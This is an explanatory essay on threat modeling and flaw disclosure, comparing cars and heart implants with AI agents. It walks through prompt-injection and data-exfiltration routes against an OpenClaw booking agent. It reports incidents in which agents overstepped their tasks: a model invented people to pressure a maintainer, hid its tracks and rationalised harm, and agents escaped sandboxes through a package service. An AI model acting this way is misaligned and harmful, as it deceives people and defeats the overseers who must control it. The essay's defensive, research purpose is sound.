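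*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) sets out a procedure for modeling threats to AI agents and applies it to OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. Its hypothetical user is a developer who runs a small online booking business alone and gives the agent orders through the messaging app Telegram. A community-made extension lets the agent read and answer customers' emails. The agent can also run commands on the developer's computer, where a file holds the password to the live customer database. OpenClaw can run commands in a sandbox, which limits their access to everything outside it, but this is off by default.

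The procedure starts with what the developer could lose. Van hamme and colleagues list seven assets, including the database, the messaging accounts and the business's customers, whom an attacker could deceive by writing from the developer's account. For each asset they rate how bad it would be if someone read it, altered it or made it unavailable. Eight of the nine resulting scenarios have a high impact.

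Next they choose four possible causes of the damage: a malicious customer with few technical skills, a competitor, an opportunistic outsider, and an accident with no attacker. Then they draw an attack tree for each scenario. The damage goes at the top, the objectives that must all be met for it to happen go below, and the routes to each objective in this setup go below that.

The scoring follows from the shape of the tree. An attacker will take the easiest route, so an objective gets the score of its likeliest route. Every objective has to succeed, so the scenario as a whole gets the score of its least likely objective. If low, moderate and high count as 1, 2 and 3, then

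risk = impact × likelihood of the least likely objective

and the result lies between 1 and 9.

A malicious customer who wants other customers' records must both make the agent follow his instructions and get the records out. He can do the first by hiding instructions in an email to customer support, and the likelihood is high because the agent's job is to read such emails. The likelihood of the second is also high because there are several ways to do it. The impact is high too, so the risk is 3 (likelihood) × 3 (impact) = 9.

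Turning on the sandbox and cutting off its network access closes one route for sending the records to the attacker. But OpenClaw's messaging tool runs outside the sandbox, so the agent can still email them. It can also put them in the address of an image in its Telegram reply, which the app loads automatically. The easiest remaining route is still rated high, so the risk stays at 9. It drops to 3 only when the developer both restricts whom the agent can email and removes suspicious addresses from its replies. Neither measure makes the agent less likely to follow the malicious email.

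The team works through two more scenarios in detail:

| Scenario | Cause | Default risk | With the sandbox | With targeted limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Theft of customer records | Malicious customer | 9 | 9 | 3 (approved recipients only, cleaned replies) |
| Database overload, bookings stop | Competitor | 9 | No improvement | 3 (limits on database queries) |
| Corruption of booking records | Agent's own mistake | 6 | No improvement | 3 (read-only access to the database) |

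In the last scenario, the developer asks the agent to cancel unpaid bookings older than 90 days, but the agent leaves out the word "unpaid". Paying customers get cancellation notices, and the payment system starts issuing refunds. The sandbox can't prevent this because the agent needs access to the database to do its work.

These scores are experts' judgements, not measurements. Likelihood never goes below 1, so no control can bring a high-impact scenario below 3. The largest fall the scale allows is from 9 to 3, and it doesn't mean that two thirds of the danger has gone. The score for the agent's mistake is probably too high, because MATRA gives each scenario the worst impact that any cause could have, and Van hamme and colleagues rate accidental damage to the records as only moderate. With that rating, the risk would be 4 by default and 2 with read-only access.

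The limit on recipients also has a more practical problem, because the attacker is a customer. If the approved list includes customers, the agent can send him the records in its reply, but if the list excludes them, the agent can't do customer support. A tighter limit would let the agent read only the sender's own bookings while it handles an email. Since that limit changes with every email, it has to be set by software that can identify the sender.

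The 2011 car table rated attacks by visibility, scale, full control and cost. Of these, MATRA comes closest to rating cost, because it compares the attacker's skill with the skill each route requires. A customer with few technical skills can write the malicious email, so it requires less skill than any of the wireless attacks on the car.

MATRA replaces full control with a separate rating for each asset. That suits agents better, since an attacker who copies the customer records has done most of the damage without controlling anything else. MATRA has no column for visibility or scale. The records could leak through Telegram without the developer clicking on anything, but the score doesn't count this separately. The analysis also covers only one business, although the same email would presumably work on any business with a similar setup. Leaving out scale is reasonable for the owner of one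 agent, but a company that supplies an agent to millions of people needs that column at least as much as a carmaker does.

### Where the car method stops working

Checkoway and colleagues could list a car's input channels and then look for a weakness behind each one, which took skill and time. With an agent, any text it reads is an input channel, and the weakness, prompt injection, is already known. Van hamme and colleagues write that current defences can make prompt injection less likely but can't rule it out. In their model, the chance that a customer's email will steer the agent stays high whatever the developer does.

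A developer can't simply forbid an agent to follow instructions it finds while working, because it needs some of them, such as those in a tool's documentation. Christodorescu and colleagues suggest that a helpful instruction differs from an attack in where it came from and how far it changes the task. But an instruction's origin is hard to establish, and how far it changes the task is a matter of degree. A tester therefore learns fairly little by showing that an outsider can get an instruction to the agent. It's more useful to assume that an outsider can, and ask what the agent could then do.

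The product also changes after the test. In the booking example, the customer has a way in only because the developer installed an email extension. Cursor's users made the Jira attack possible by turning off approvals. Drivers also change the product when they plug an insurer's dongle into their car, but an agent's user can make such changes several times a day. Some agents can change themselves. By default, OpenClaw's main session runs with the user's privileges and outside a sandbox, so an injected instruction could in theory switch off its security settings. Eykholt and colleagues regard this as a consequence of letting an agent act as the user, not as a fixable bug.

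Jenkins and colleagues pose three open research questions: when a one-off approval is enough, what evidence should justify a new one, and who may withdraw approval when an agent gets an update or a new tool. A workable habit would be to check whether each new connection lets outsiders write to the agent, and whether it gives the agent a new way to send or alter something. The email extension does both, so adding it should probably trigger a new threat model, whereas a connection to a weather forecast barely does either.

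AI agents also behave less repeatably than conventional car components. Eslami and Yu (2025), in *Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles*, point out that the main car security standards assume predictable components, which no longer holds once a car contains an AI agent. Repeating an attack on a second car, as the Chinese competitions required, is therefore a less reliable check for agents. Rare failures are a bigger problem for testers. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a model that correctly refuses unauthorised access 99% of the time, and an attacker who can keep trying will eventually reach the other 1%.

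### The agent as its own attacker

Halperin's team could assume that an implant tries to follow its protocol. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran into a case where the equivalent assumption failed.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine test of hacking ability in which agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models, gave them access to the internet, and turned off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the real internet that went beyond the task. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of 43 runs.

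In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also left behind accounts and files that other agents working on the same task found and used. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no real-world harm, though it says some actions had limited effects.

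No outsider had attacked the agent or told it to deceive anyone. AISI says it was trying to complete a hard task and kept looking for ways to do it. The test conditions explain some of the behaviour. Nobody had told the agent to leave real people alone, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led it to believe that no permitted solution existed. But it also behaved this way in some runs where it had everything it needed. The test shows that such behaviour is possible, though it could be much rarer in ordinary use, with the filters on.

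MATRA covers damage without an attacker, but it treats such damage as a slip, like the missing word "unpaid", and scores it by the chance that the model makes a mistake. Mythos 5, by contrast, searched for routes, tried several and covered its tracks, as a skilled human attacker would. A threat model for a capable agent should probably include the agent itself as a highly skilled attacker already inside the system.

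Testers can't settle the matter by asking the model, either. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the test in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar results, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5. Such justifications could mislead anyone who monitors an agent by reading its reasoning.

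Anthropic found no single root cause for this biased reasoning when it searched the model's training, but reports that the problem has decreased across its production models over time. This trend is encouraging, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether a particular model is safe to release.

A test before release could easily miss an attack like the one on the open-source project, which came mainly from one run. If Mythos 5 had about a 1 in 43 chance of making such an attack in any given run, a company that tested it in ten runs would have seen no attack about 79% of the time.

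Other developers also had incidents in 2026. OpenAI's agents found a way out of a test environment, and earlier tests by Anthropic and Meta accidentally had internet access. Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the causes were different but the common failure was a lack of monitoring. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic and stopped the runs within about an hour of the alert, but the unsanctioned behaviour had begun three days earlier. The alert came from general network monitoring because nobody was watching the test as it ran.

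### Treating the model as an untrusted part

The central claim of *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* is that security can't depend on the model behaving well if outside text can steer it, it makes mistakes, and it may act against its owner's wishes. Operating systems are the example to follow, because they don't assume that the programs they run are trustworthy.

In an agent built this way, the model can only request an action. A separate program, called a reference monitor, compares the request with a written policy and allows or blocks it. The model must not be able to change the policy, or to reach an email account or a file without going through the monitor. If this works, the monitor blocks a request to send the customer database to a stranger whether it results from an injected instruction, a mistake or a dishonest agent. After its own incident, AISI (2026) similarly wrote that test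 environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

Eslami and Yu propose a similar arrangement for cars. One agent in their design talks to the driver and another suggests manoeuvres, but neither controls the brakes or steering. A simple program with fixed rules checks each suggestion against limits on acceleration, distance and traffic law before the car acts on it. This check is easier to build for a car than for an office agent, because physical limits are easy to write as rules and "don't share anything sensitive" is not.

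Training a model to be more robust stops many attacks. But Fernandes, Jha and their co-authors argue that if an agent relies on this training alone, permission depends on how the model interprets an ambiguous sentence, and an attacker can change that interpretation by rewording the input. They support using both training and external limits.

A harder objection is that a sufficiently capable agent will break out of whatever contains it. The OpenAI incident seems to support this. During internal training and evaluation, agents in separate sandboxes used a shared service for downloading software packages to communicate with each other and reach the internet. They then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

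The systems-security team replies that the containment was incomplete, because the package service could make connections on the agents' behalf and nothing checked them. That is a fair diagnosis, and it identifies another flaw in how components connect. But almost any escape can be described afterwards as a gap in the containment. The team's stronger argument is that written limits can be inspected and tightened. A company that finds a gap can close it while keeping every earlier restriction in place, whereas retraining a model doesn't guarantee that earlier restrictions will still hold.

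The main drawback of restricting an agent's access is that the agent becomes less useful. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes this drawback without giving figures, but the booking business provides an example. Read-only access to the database prevents the mistaken cancellations, but also the ones the developer asked for. Van hamme and colleagues mention an alternative in which the agent prepares each change and a person confirms it. Bookings can then still be cancelled through the agent, but the developer has to review each change, and the safeguard fails if the developer confirms without reading.

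Tracking where information came from also has a drawback. A system can label each piece of text by source and forbid, for example, sending anything from the customer database to an unapproved address. But a model mixes everything it reads, so to be safe the system has to assume that the model's output carries the labels of all its inputs. After a few steps every output carries every label, and the system has to block nearly everything or start making exceptions. One way to reduce the problem is to have the model first write its plan as a short program, which ordinary software can check before it runs. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a system called CaMeL that works this way. It needs tools with clear meanings, such as "send email to", and is harder to apply to an agent that clicks around on websites.

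Somebody also has to write the policies. OpenClaw has separate permission lists for the whole system, each agent, each session and each tool, with complicated rules about which takes precedence. Eykholt and colleagues warn that users will misconfigure them, and that an automatic audit may miss the error because the settings are valid, even though they aren't what the user meant. They would rather have specialists supply ready-made sandboxes that developers can plug in. These sandboxes would have closed some of the holes they found in IBM's tests, such as the unrestricted network access, but wouldn't determine which customer's bookings the agent may read.

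## How flaws in cars and implants were disclosed

Even a careful threat model misses some flaws, which outsiders may find once the product is on sale. Whoever finds one has to decide whom to tell, when, and how much to publish. Researchers made these choices differently in four well-known cases: the defibrillator study of 2008, the car that the Washington and San Diego researchers attacked from 2010 on, a Jeep in 2015, and heart implants made by St. Jude Medical in 2016. The order of events in these cases is weaker evidence than one might expect that publicity works and secrecy fails.

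### Four ways to disclose a flaw

In *private reporting*, someone who finds a flaw tells the maker, and perhaps a regulator, and leaves them to decide what to do. The public may never hear about the flaw, or may hear about it without learning which product has it. This gives attackers no help, but it puts little pressure on a maker that does nothing.

*Coordinated disclosure* also starts with a private report, but the finder publishes the flaw after it is fixed or an agreed time has passed. The agreed period of secrecy, called an embargo, gives the maker time to fix the flaw and a deadline.

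*Full publication* means releasing everything, including working details, without waiting for a fix. Users can immediately take any protective steps available, but attackers get the same information at the same time.

In *disclosure for profit*, the finder passes the flaw to someone who can make money from its release, such as an investor who has bet that the maker's shares will fall. The worse the news looks, the more the investor earns. Bug bounties, the programmes through which many makers pay outsiders for reports, don't belong in this group because the maker is paying for a chance to repair its product.

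Real cases rarely fit one of these descriptions exactly, because a finder can withhold the maker's name, the working details and the date separately. The Jeep researchers, for example, named the maker but withheld part of their code.

### The defibrillator study

Halperin and colleagues put their paper on their website in March 2008, two months before they were due to present it at a conference. It named the implant's maker and model but left out the details a reader would need to copy the attacks. Contrary to the custom of their field, they described no scenario in which someone attacks a patient, because health is a sensitive subject for many people. For every flaw, they proposed a remedy or at least a technical direction, including the buzzer and the key sent as sound.

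The researchers published because implants were about to become more complex, and they wanted manufacturers to address the risks before then. Kohno later listed industry and the FDA among the parties the researchers had to talk to, though his slides give no date for a first report to Medtronic.

The team also planned how the public would hear about the study. Kohno describes three options. The researchers could do nothing and risk losing control of the story. They could hype it, which would get the attention of industry and the FDA but frighten patients. Or they could go to respected news outlets early and undersell it, which they did. They told reporters that patients had no reason to be concerned, prepared a page of answers for anyone who was worried, and avoided words like "hacker" and "attacker".

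This worked only in part. The press release about the study was headlined *Researchers Hack Defibrillators* (2008). Scientific American's *Heart-Stopper* opened with criminals striking down a politician through a pacemaker, the kind of scenario the team had kept out of its paper, though it also reported that patients were in no imminent danger.

The effect on products is harder to trace. Two years later, Maisel and Kohno (2010), in *Improving the Security and Privacy of Implantable Medical Devices*, were still calling for regulators and scientists to act. They compared implants with the drug supply before 1982, when cyanide-laced Tylenol killed seven people and the scare led to new laws and packaging. Some time after October 2016, the security researcher Billy Rios reported on his blog XS-Sniper that any pacemaker programmer could still reprogram any pacemaker from the same maker, a weakness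 Halperin's team had described in 2008. Rios thought patient care needs had influenced the design, so the weakness has probably persisted partly because of a deliberate choice to favour emergency access.

In March 2019 the US government issued two notices about wireless flaws in Medtronic heart devices, covering hundreds of thousands of implants, programmers and home monitors (Mulero, 2019, *FDA, DHS Alert to Cybersecurity Flaws Affecting Medtronic Cardiac Devices, Programmers, Monitors*). The flaws were in a radio protocol called Conexus, so the notices don't show that Medtronic ignored the 2008 findings, but its products still had wireless flaws eleven years later.

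### The General Motors car

The sedan left unnamed in the 2010 and 2011 studies was a Chevrolet Impala, made by General Motors (GM), and the telematics unit the team broke into by phone was GM's OnStar system. The researchers warned GM in the spring of 2010, according to *Millions of General Motors' cars were vulnerable to hackers* (Cluley, 2015). The University of Washington's computer science department (UW CSE) says they also told federal regulators.

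The researchers then published two papers that left out the car's brand and some of the details, to stop criminals from copying the attack. When they demonstrated the attack on television, they covered the car's logos with masking tape. The car blog Jalopnik still recognised the Impala after *60 Minutes* broadcast a demonstration in February 2015.

GM repaired later versions of OnStar and tried from 2010 to late 2014 to shield the cars already on the road, but none of these measures fully stopped the attack on the older units. It then sent a complete fix to millions of cars over the mobile network, starting in November 2014 and finishing in early 2015. Full protection took nearly five years. The researchers were surprised that GM could do this remotely, because they had believed that owners would have to bring each car to a dealer.

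Jeff Massimilla, GM's head of product cybersecurity, explained the delay in patching by saying that five years earlier the company "was not structured optimally" to deal with the problem. The researchers' own department similarly blamed an unprepared industry more than negligence. Koscher said only that an earlier patch would certainly have been better.

emptywheel's *Another Reason GM May Have Come Around to CISA* (2015), a blog post on the case, offers a less flattering explanation. By November 2014 GM was under heavy criticism for sitting on a deadly fault in its ignition switches, and it knew that *60 Minutes* was about to show its car. The post infers a motive from the timing, which is weak evidence, but GM could have been both unprepared in 2010 and embarrassed in 2014.

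Stefan Savage, the San Diego computer scientist who led the project with Kohno, told Wired in 2015 that if he were doing the research again, he would reconsider shielding GM from public pressure. By then the group had already changed its practice. In August 2015 Savage, Koscher and others published an attack on insurers' plug-in dongles and named every company whose flaws they had used.

The quiet approach still succeeded in some respects. Kohno credits the car research, directly or indirectly, with a car security task force at the engineering society SAE, $60 million of research money from the US defence agency DARPA, a new testing laboratory at the car safety regulator, and a lot of hiring by carmakers. None of this required the public to know the brand. If the secrecy harmed anyone, it was the owners of the older cars, who couldn't ask GM about a flaw they had never heard of.

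### The Jeep

Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek gave Fiat Chrysler about nine months' notice before they published. The company already knew of the weakness they used. Its own account, which FCA US (2015), its American arm, filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and a few other records give this sequence:

- **January 2014:** An outside firm's security test shows that a communications port on the radio is open by mistake and accepts commands from anyone. The supplier starts work on a fix.
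- **July 2014:** The first improvements go into new cars of the 2015 model year. Older cars get nothing yet.
- **October 2014:** Miller and Valasek tell the company about their research.
- **14 July 2015:** A company committee approves free software updates for cars already sold.
- **15 July:** The company tells NHTSA that it plans a service bulletin to dealers and letters to customers.
- **16 July:** It releases the update.
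- **20 July:** NHTSA receives Miller and Valasek's report.
- **21 July:** Wired publishes the demonstration. NHTSA asks the company to treat the repair as a safety recall.
- **23 July:** The mobile carrier, Sprint, closes the port to outside traffic across the country, and the company recalls about 1.4 million vehicles.
- **August:** Miller and Valasek present the details at two security conferences.

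The company therefore waited 18 months before it told the regulator. It said it had been working on a fix and didn't consider the flaw a safety defect, and its committee still held that position on the day of the recall. A spokesman also said that nobody at the company knew the exact method before July 2015, according to Claims Journal. That may well be true, but attackers got in through the open port, which the company had thought serious enough to close in new cars a year earlier. Autoblog (2015) reported that the company learned of the flaws only from Miller and Valasek, but the company's own chronology contradicts this.

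The demonstration was much more aggressive than anything the university teams had done. Miller and Valasek cut the transmission of a Jeep while a Wired reporter was driving it on Interstate 64 near St. Louis. The reporter had agreed to take part, but *More disturbing details about the Jeep hack* (Levin, 2015) describes him as badly frightened, with a lorry coming up behind him. The other drivers on the road had not consented. Koscher's group did its braking tests on a disused runway, which shows that researchers can test a moving car without putting strangers at risk.

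Valasek defended the public demonstration by saying that "people dismiss it" when researchers don't show everything they can do. His team planned to publish code for getting in remotely, which would no longer work on updated cars (Insurance Journal, *Staged Hacking Shows Vulnerability of Connected Vehicles*, 2015), but they held back important parts of the rest (Cole, *Security Flaw in Uconnect Lets Hackers Remotely Kill Jeep's Engine*, 2015). The harder step was getting from the entertainment system to the network that controls the car, and they estimated that it would take other top hackers months.

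Fiat Chrysler still objected to any release of "how-to" information that might help criminals. Miller and Valasek thought the code would help carmakers learn to block such attacks. Despite this disagreement, coordination produced a patch that seemed to work when Miller tested it before the conference.

The publicity may also have damaged relations with other carmakers. At least two had planned to announce at the August conference that they would cooperate with security researchers, but they pulled back after the Jeep story. Packet Storm's *We're Just At The Beginning Of The Auto Hacking Era* attributes this account to Joshua Corman, a founder of the safety group I Am The Cavalry.

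### The St. Jude implants

MedSec, a security company founded in 2015, examined heart devices and their supporting equipment from four makers and concluded that St. Jude Medical's were by far the most vulnerable. St. Jude had an email address for vulnerability reports, but MedSec instead took its findings to Muddy Waters, an investment firm known for short-selling (selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply). SecurityWeek's *Security Firm Discloses Medical Device Flaws as Part of Investment Strategy* reports that Muddy Waters hired MedSec as a consultant, licensed the research, and agreed to pay MedSec according to the profit on the investment.

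The two firms published their report and disclosed their arrangement on 25 August 2016, without first warning St. Jude privately. The report described attacks that could make an implant malfunction or run down its battery, and predicted that St. Jude could lose close to half its revenue for about two years. It gave few technical details, which protected patients but made its claims hard to check.

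MedSec's chief executive, Justine Bone, feared that St. Jude would "sweep this under the rug" if MedSec approached it directly. She also argued that patients had a right to know about their risks. St. Jude called the accusations "absolutely untrue".

St. Jude's shares fell by as much as 10% that day, according to *Hacking Report on St. Jude Pacemakers Was Flawed, Researchers Say* (Pressman, 2016). By the following Monday they were only about 3% below their level before the report. Abbott had already agreed to buy St. Jude at $85 a share, which probably limited the fall.

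Researchers at a University of Michigan centre led by Kevin Fu, from the 2008 study, then tried to check the report. They reproduced the error messages that MedSec had offered as proof, with no security flaw involved. Fu compared the claim to thinking that hackers had taken over a computer when its owner had forgotten to plug in the keyboard. The group called the report inconclusive but did not call it false.

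That autumn, the cryptographer Matthew Green joined a team that tested the central claim more directly. He described the work in *A few notes on Medsec and St. Jude Medical* on his blog, Cryptography Engineering. The team watched MedSec send commands to a defibrillator from an altered home transmitter, a device meant only to collect data from a patient's implant, and measured the resulting shocks at the implant's leads. The team then prepared a second transmitter itself and controlled the implant from several feet away.

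The test didn't involve a patient or an attack over the internet, and MedSec hadn't claimed that it could hijack transmitters in people's homes. Muddy Waters' lawyers had hired the team, and Green was paid for his time. But the team itself repeated the attack, which is stronger evidence than a screenshot. Fu's criticism and Green's result can both be right, since MedSec could have found a real flaw and published poor evidence for it.

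The regulators had no financial stake in the dispute. On 9 January 2017 the FDA and ICS-CERT, a US government team that handles security flaws in industrial and medical equipment, confirmed vulnerabilities in the home transmitter. St. Jude released a patch the same day. ICS-CERT rated the problem 8.9 out of 10, just short of "critical", and thought that an attacker would need a high level of skill, whereas MedSec had said that even low-level hackers could carry out attacks. *FDA, DHS Find Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities in St. Jude Heart Devices* (Mezher, 2017) reports that some flaws remained and that Bone considered them serious. The FDA still concluded that the benefits of the devices outweighed the risks.

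MedSec was therefore right that the flaws existed, which St. Jude had flatly denied. MedSec's forecast for the company's business was much less accurate. Muddy Waters had raised the possibility of a halt in sales, but this hadn't happened by January 2017, although Green reports that the FDA later issued a recall for many of the devices.

### Did publicity get the flaws fixed?

Three of the cases have dates that allow a rough comparison:

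| Case | Maker learned of the flaw | Public could tell which maker | Repair for products in use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GM | Spring 2010 | About February 2015 | November 2014 to early 2015 |
| Jeep | January 2014 | 21 July 2015 | 16 July 2015 |
| St. Jude | 25 August 2016, if not earlier | 25 August 2016 | 9 January 2017, in part |

St. Jude looks like the best evidence that publicity gets flaws fixed, though the company also had other reasons to settle the matter. It denied the reported flaws in August and had a patch in under five months. Abbott was buying the company for $25 billion at the time, and the sale closed the week before the patch came out. The US government had also investigated St. Jude and several other makers as early as 2014.

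In both car cases, the maker began the repair before the public knew which company's car had the flaw. The expectation of publicity could still have mattered. Fiat Chrysler contacted NHTSA after Miller and Valasek told it that they would present the flaw at a conference, and GM sent its update when a broadcast was coming. If expected publicity led to the repairs, a maker needs to know that publication is coming and roughly when, and the highway stunt was not needed to get a patch written.

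The stunt probably did turn an optional update into a recall, but it's hard to be sure, because NHTSA received the researchers' report one day before Wired published its story and asked for a recall on the day the story appeared. A private report to the regulator might have been enough to prompt the recall, but nobody had sent one in the 18 months before the company's call.

The strongest point in favour of publicity is that Sprint closed the port on its mobile network two days after the story, a year and a half after the company learned of the weakness. This removed the long-range danger without any owner having to do anything. Testing in one market was complete by 22 July, though, so some of the work may have begun before the story.

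A few months before the Jeep story, *60 Minutes* had shown the same sort of attack and little happened. Miller said this was because people "couldn't relate it to real life". The programme had hidden the car's brand and used a closed course. His explanation seems plausible for public interest, but it explains less about repairs, because GM had almost finished its update by the time of the broadcast, whereas many Jeep owners still had to install theirs.

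The cases also date from different years, and GM's repairs became faster over that time. In July 2015 GM learned that a researcher could break into its OnStar phone app, and it had repaired its server by the next morning, as Claims Journal reports. It fixed a second problem in the app in less than a day. GM had needed almost five years to fix the Impala. Some of the improvement surely comes from GM's new security staff, and some because a company can change its own server far more easily than a computer in somebody's car. By January 2016 Savage was predicting that every carmaker would soon have remote updates, according to UC San Diego's *Stefan Savage Addresses Auto Security Vulnerabilities at USENIX Enigma Conference*. A flaw that took years to repair in 2010 might take weeks in a later car, even without publicity.

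Any list of well-known disclosures will also make private reporting look worse than it is, because reporters write about flaws when a company delays or a researcher does something dramatic. A flaw that the maker quietly repairs after a private email usually gets no coverage.

It's also unclear how much harm the secrecy did. Savage notes in a recent keynote, *Research Only?*, that after some fifteen years of published attacks there is little evidence of similar ones outside research. Owners of the older GM cars were exposed for years and apparently came to no harm. Criminals don't seem to have used the Jeep research either, which weakens Fiat Chrysler's warning about publication.

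Four cases are too few to separate all these causes. The most defensible reading is that open-ended secrecy gave GM too little reason to hurry, and that a private report with a firm publication date achieves most of what a public spectacle would. Savage's change of practice fits this fairly well, since naming a company puts pressure on it without telling criminals how to attack its product.

When a finder holds back the details of an attack, outsiders cannot check the claim. In 2008 the expert reviewers of a scientific conference did the checking. Miller and Valasek gave a demonstration, and NHTSA got a written report. MedSec offered the public screenshots, and a paid expert team and two government agencies had to establish what was true. A finder who wants to keep an attack secret and still be believed needs a trusted party who can see the evidence.

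### Patients who take fright

Fear does more harm with an implant than with a car. A worried Jeep owner could install the update or leave the car at home until a dealer did it, but a defibrillator patient can't put the device aside for a week. A person who refuses an implant because of a news story gives up protection against a fairly common cause of death to avoid an attack that, as far as the 2008 team knew, had never happened to anyone. The team insisted that nothing in its report should put patients off a device their doctor recommended.

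In the St. Jude case, the home transmitter received the repair over its own connection, so the FDA told patients to keep using it. A patient who unplugged it after reading that it was the weak point would have lost both the monitoring and the patch. This risk helps explain Kohno's effort to undersell, and it's the best argument against what MedSec did. A short-seller profits from alarming investors, and alarming investors about a heart implant also alarms the patients who have one.

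Bone's argument that patients have a right to know is strongest for people who don't yet have an implant, because they and their doctors can choose between makers. MedSec's comparison of four makers could have helped them, but later work by Rios's firm makes the ranking look less helpful. The firm found more than 8,000 known flaws in third-party software used in programmers sold by four makers, and concluded that the whole industry had trouble with updates. It told the makers about their specific flaws, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. Patients could learn from this work that the problem was widespread, without anyone having a financial interest in frightening them about one brand.

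People who already have the implant can do little with the information until there is a repair, so a short embargo does them little harm and spares them months of worry. There is more reason to tell them sooner if the maker refuses to act or someone has started to use the flaw.

### The legal risk to researchers

Someone who finds a flaw may also keep quiet for fear of a lawsuit. In the United States, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act makes it illegal to get past a technical lock that protects a copyrighted work. The software in a car or an implant is copyrighted, so researchers who break such a lock to look for flaws could break the law even on a device they own. US authorities have made exemptions for good-faith security research on cars and medical devices. The one for medical devices took effect in October 2016, according to XS-Sniper. The exemptions are temporary, and the government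 reviews them every three years.

The medical exemption came too late for the 2008 team and for MedSec's report, and it covers only part of the legal risk to researchers. St. Jude sued MedSec and Muddy Waters for defamation. That claim concerned what they published, not how they accessed the software, so a copyright exemption was no defence. The suit also delayed public discussion of the evidence. Green wrote that he hadn't been able to describe the Miami tests earlier, partly because of the dispute, which was still going on when he did describe them.

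Researchers can more easily withstand a lawsuit like this with an investment firm and its lawyers on their side. A university group or a lone researcher would normally have neither, and might reasonably decide to say less or nothing. Makers that threaten to sue people who report flaws privately could therefore get fewer private reports and see more flaws disclosed through short-sellers.

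## Reporting flaws in AI agents

A few ordinary conditions made it workable for the car researchers to report flaws privately. An engineer at GM could see that taking over a car by phone was a flaw. The researchers knew which company to write to, and that company could change the product, even if it took years. A secret shared by a few people also tended to stay secret. With AI agents, companies disagree about what counts as a flaw, one flaw can involve several companies, and AI tools have made some secrets much harder to keep.

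### What vendors accept as a flaw

Companies that want to hear about flaws usually publish a policy that says which reports they accept, whether they pay, and what researchers may do. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for such policies at 264 companies whose products rely substantially on AI. They took the companies from lists by the market analyst Gartner and searched bug bounty platforms, company websites and the standard file where many websites list a security contact.

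Researchers found no reporting channel at 96 of the companies they studied, or 36%. Another 40% ran bug bounties, 16% took reports without paying for them, and the rest offered little more than an email address. Only 48 companies mentioned AI problems in their policies. Model makers did better than the others, as about half mentioned AI and only 8% lacked a channel.

The study then counted how often the policies accepted or excluded particular AI problems:

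| Problem | Accepted | Excluded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access to data the user has no right to see | 9 | 0 |
| Actions beyond the user's authority | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules) | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements by the model) | 1 | 6 |

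Prompt injection comes up only 14 times among 264 companies, so an acceptance rate of 71% is weak evidence of how a typical vendor would respond. Still, vendors are much more likely to accept a problem described by what the attacker obtained than one described by how the model misbehaved, which is useful to know when writing a report.

Companies gave various reasons for exclusions. Eight wanted a demonstrable effect on security, seven regarded the behaviour as expected, and five said it couldn't be reproduced reliably. OpenAI wrote in its policy that model issues were a poor fit for a bounty because they "cannot be fixed directly". The phrase in the study's title comes from Google, whose policy describes abuse risks as often inherent to a product's features. Google gave this as the reason it has a separate channel for such reports. Piao and colleagues read statements like these as admissions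 that vendors are selling products they can never completely fix.

Google excluded jailbreaking partly because it affects only the user's own session. This is reasonable for a chatbot, where the person breaking the rules is also the one reading the answer. The reasoning fails for an agent that reads emails and web pages written by other people, because in that case the attacker is not the account holder. A vendor that classifies prompt injection as jailbreaking would therefore exclude the most important attacks on agents.

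Some policies accept a report about a model only if the model's output changes a victim's account or data. This rule suits agents fairly well, since a tester should assume that hostile text will reach the model. Applied literally, though, it would exclude the theft of customer records from the booking business, because the malicious customer copies the records and changes nothing. A better rule would also cover data that leaves the account.

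The requirement that a reported flaw be reproducible needs more adjustment for AI agents, because an injected instruction might work only once in a hundred attempts and still be dangerous. A flaw report could give the number of attempts and successes, and the vendor could decide in advance what success rate it considers serious.

These policies date from August 2025 or earlier, and companies have been changing them quickly. A company may also fix AI flaws even if its policy doesn't mention them. Cursor's policy didn't, but the company patched a prompt injection flaw that let an attacker run code through its agent, and published a notice about it.

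Vendors also respond differently to particular flaws. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) lists two agent flaws with 2026 numbers in the CVE system, the public catalogue that security teams use to track vulnerabilities. One is ShareLeak, in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a product for building agents, and the other is an attack called Reprompt. A CVE number lets a customer's security team look up an agent flaw as it would any other software flaw, but it doesn't show that a repair works.

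By contrast, Cursor has described its agent's ability to read files without asking as intended behaviour, although it treated running an attacker's code as a flaw. It also lets users list files that the agent should leave alone. Cursor's position is defensible, since programmers would find an agent that asked about every file unbearable. But broad permissions make an injected instruction more damaging, and a researcher who reports only the permissions will probably hear that the product is working as designed.

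### One flaw, several addresses

GM was the one obvious company for the Washington and San Diego researchers to report to, because it sold the whole car and could deal with its own suppliers. Someone who finds a flaw in an agent may have to decide whether to report it to the company that made the model, the company that built the agent, the maker of the tool or the business that put them together.

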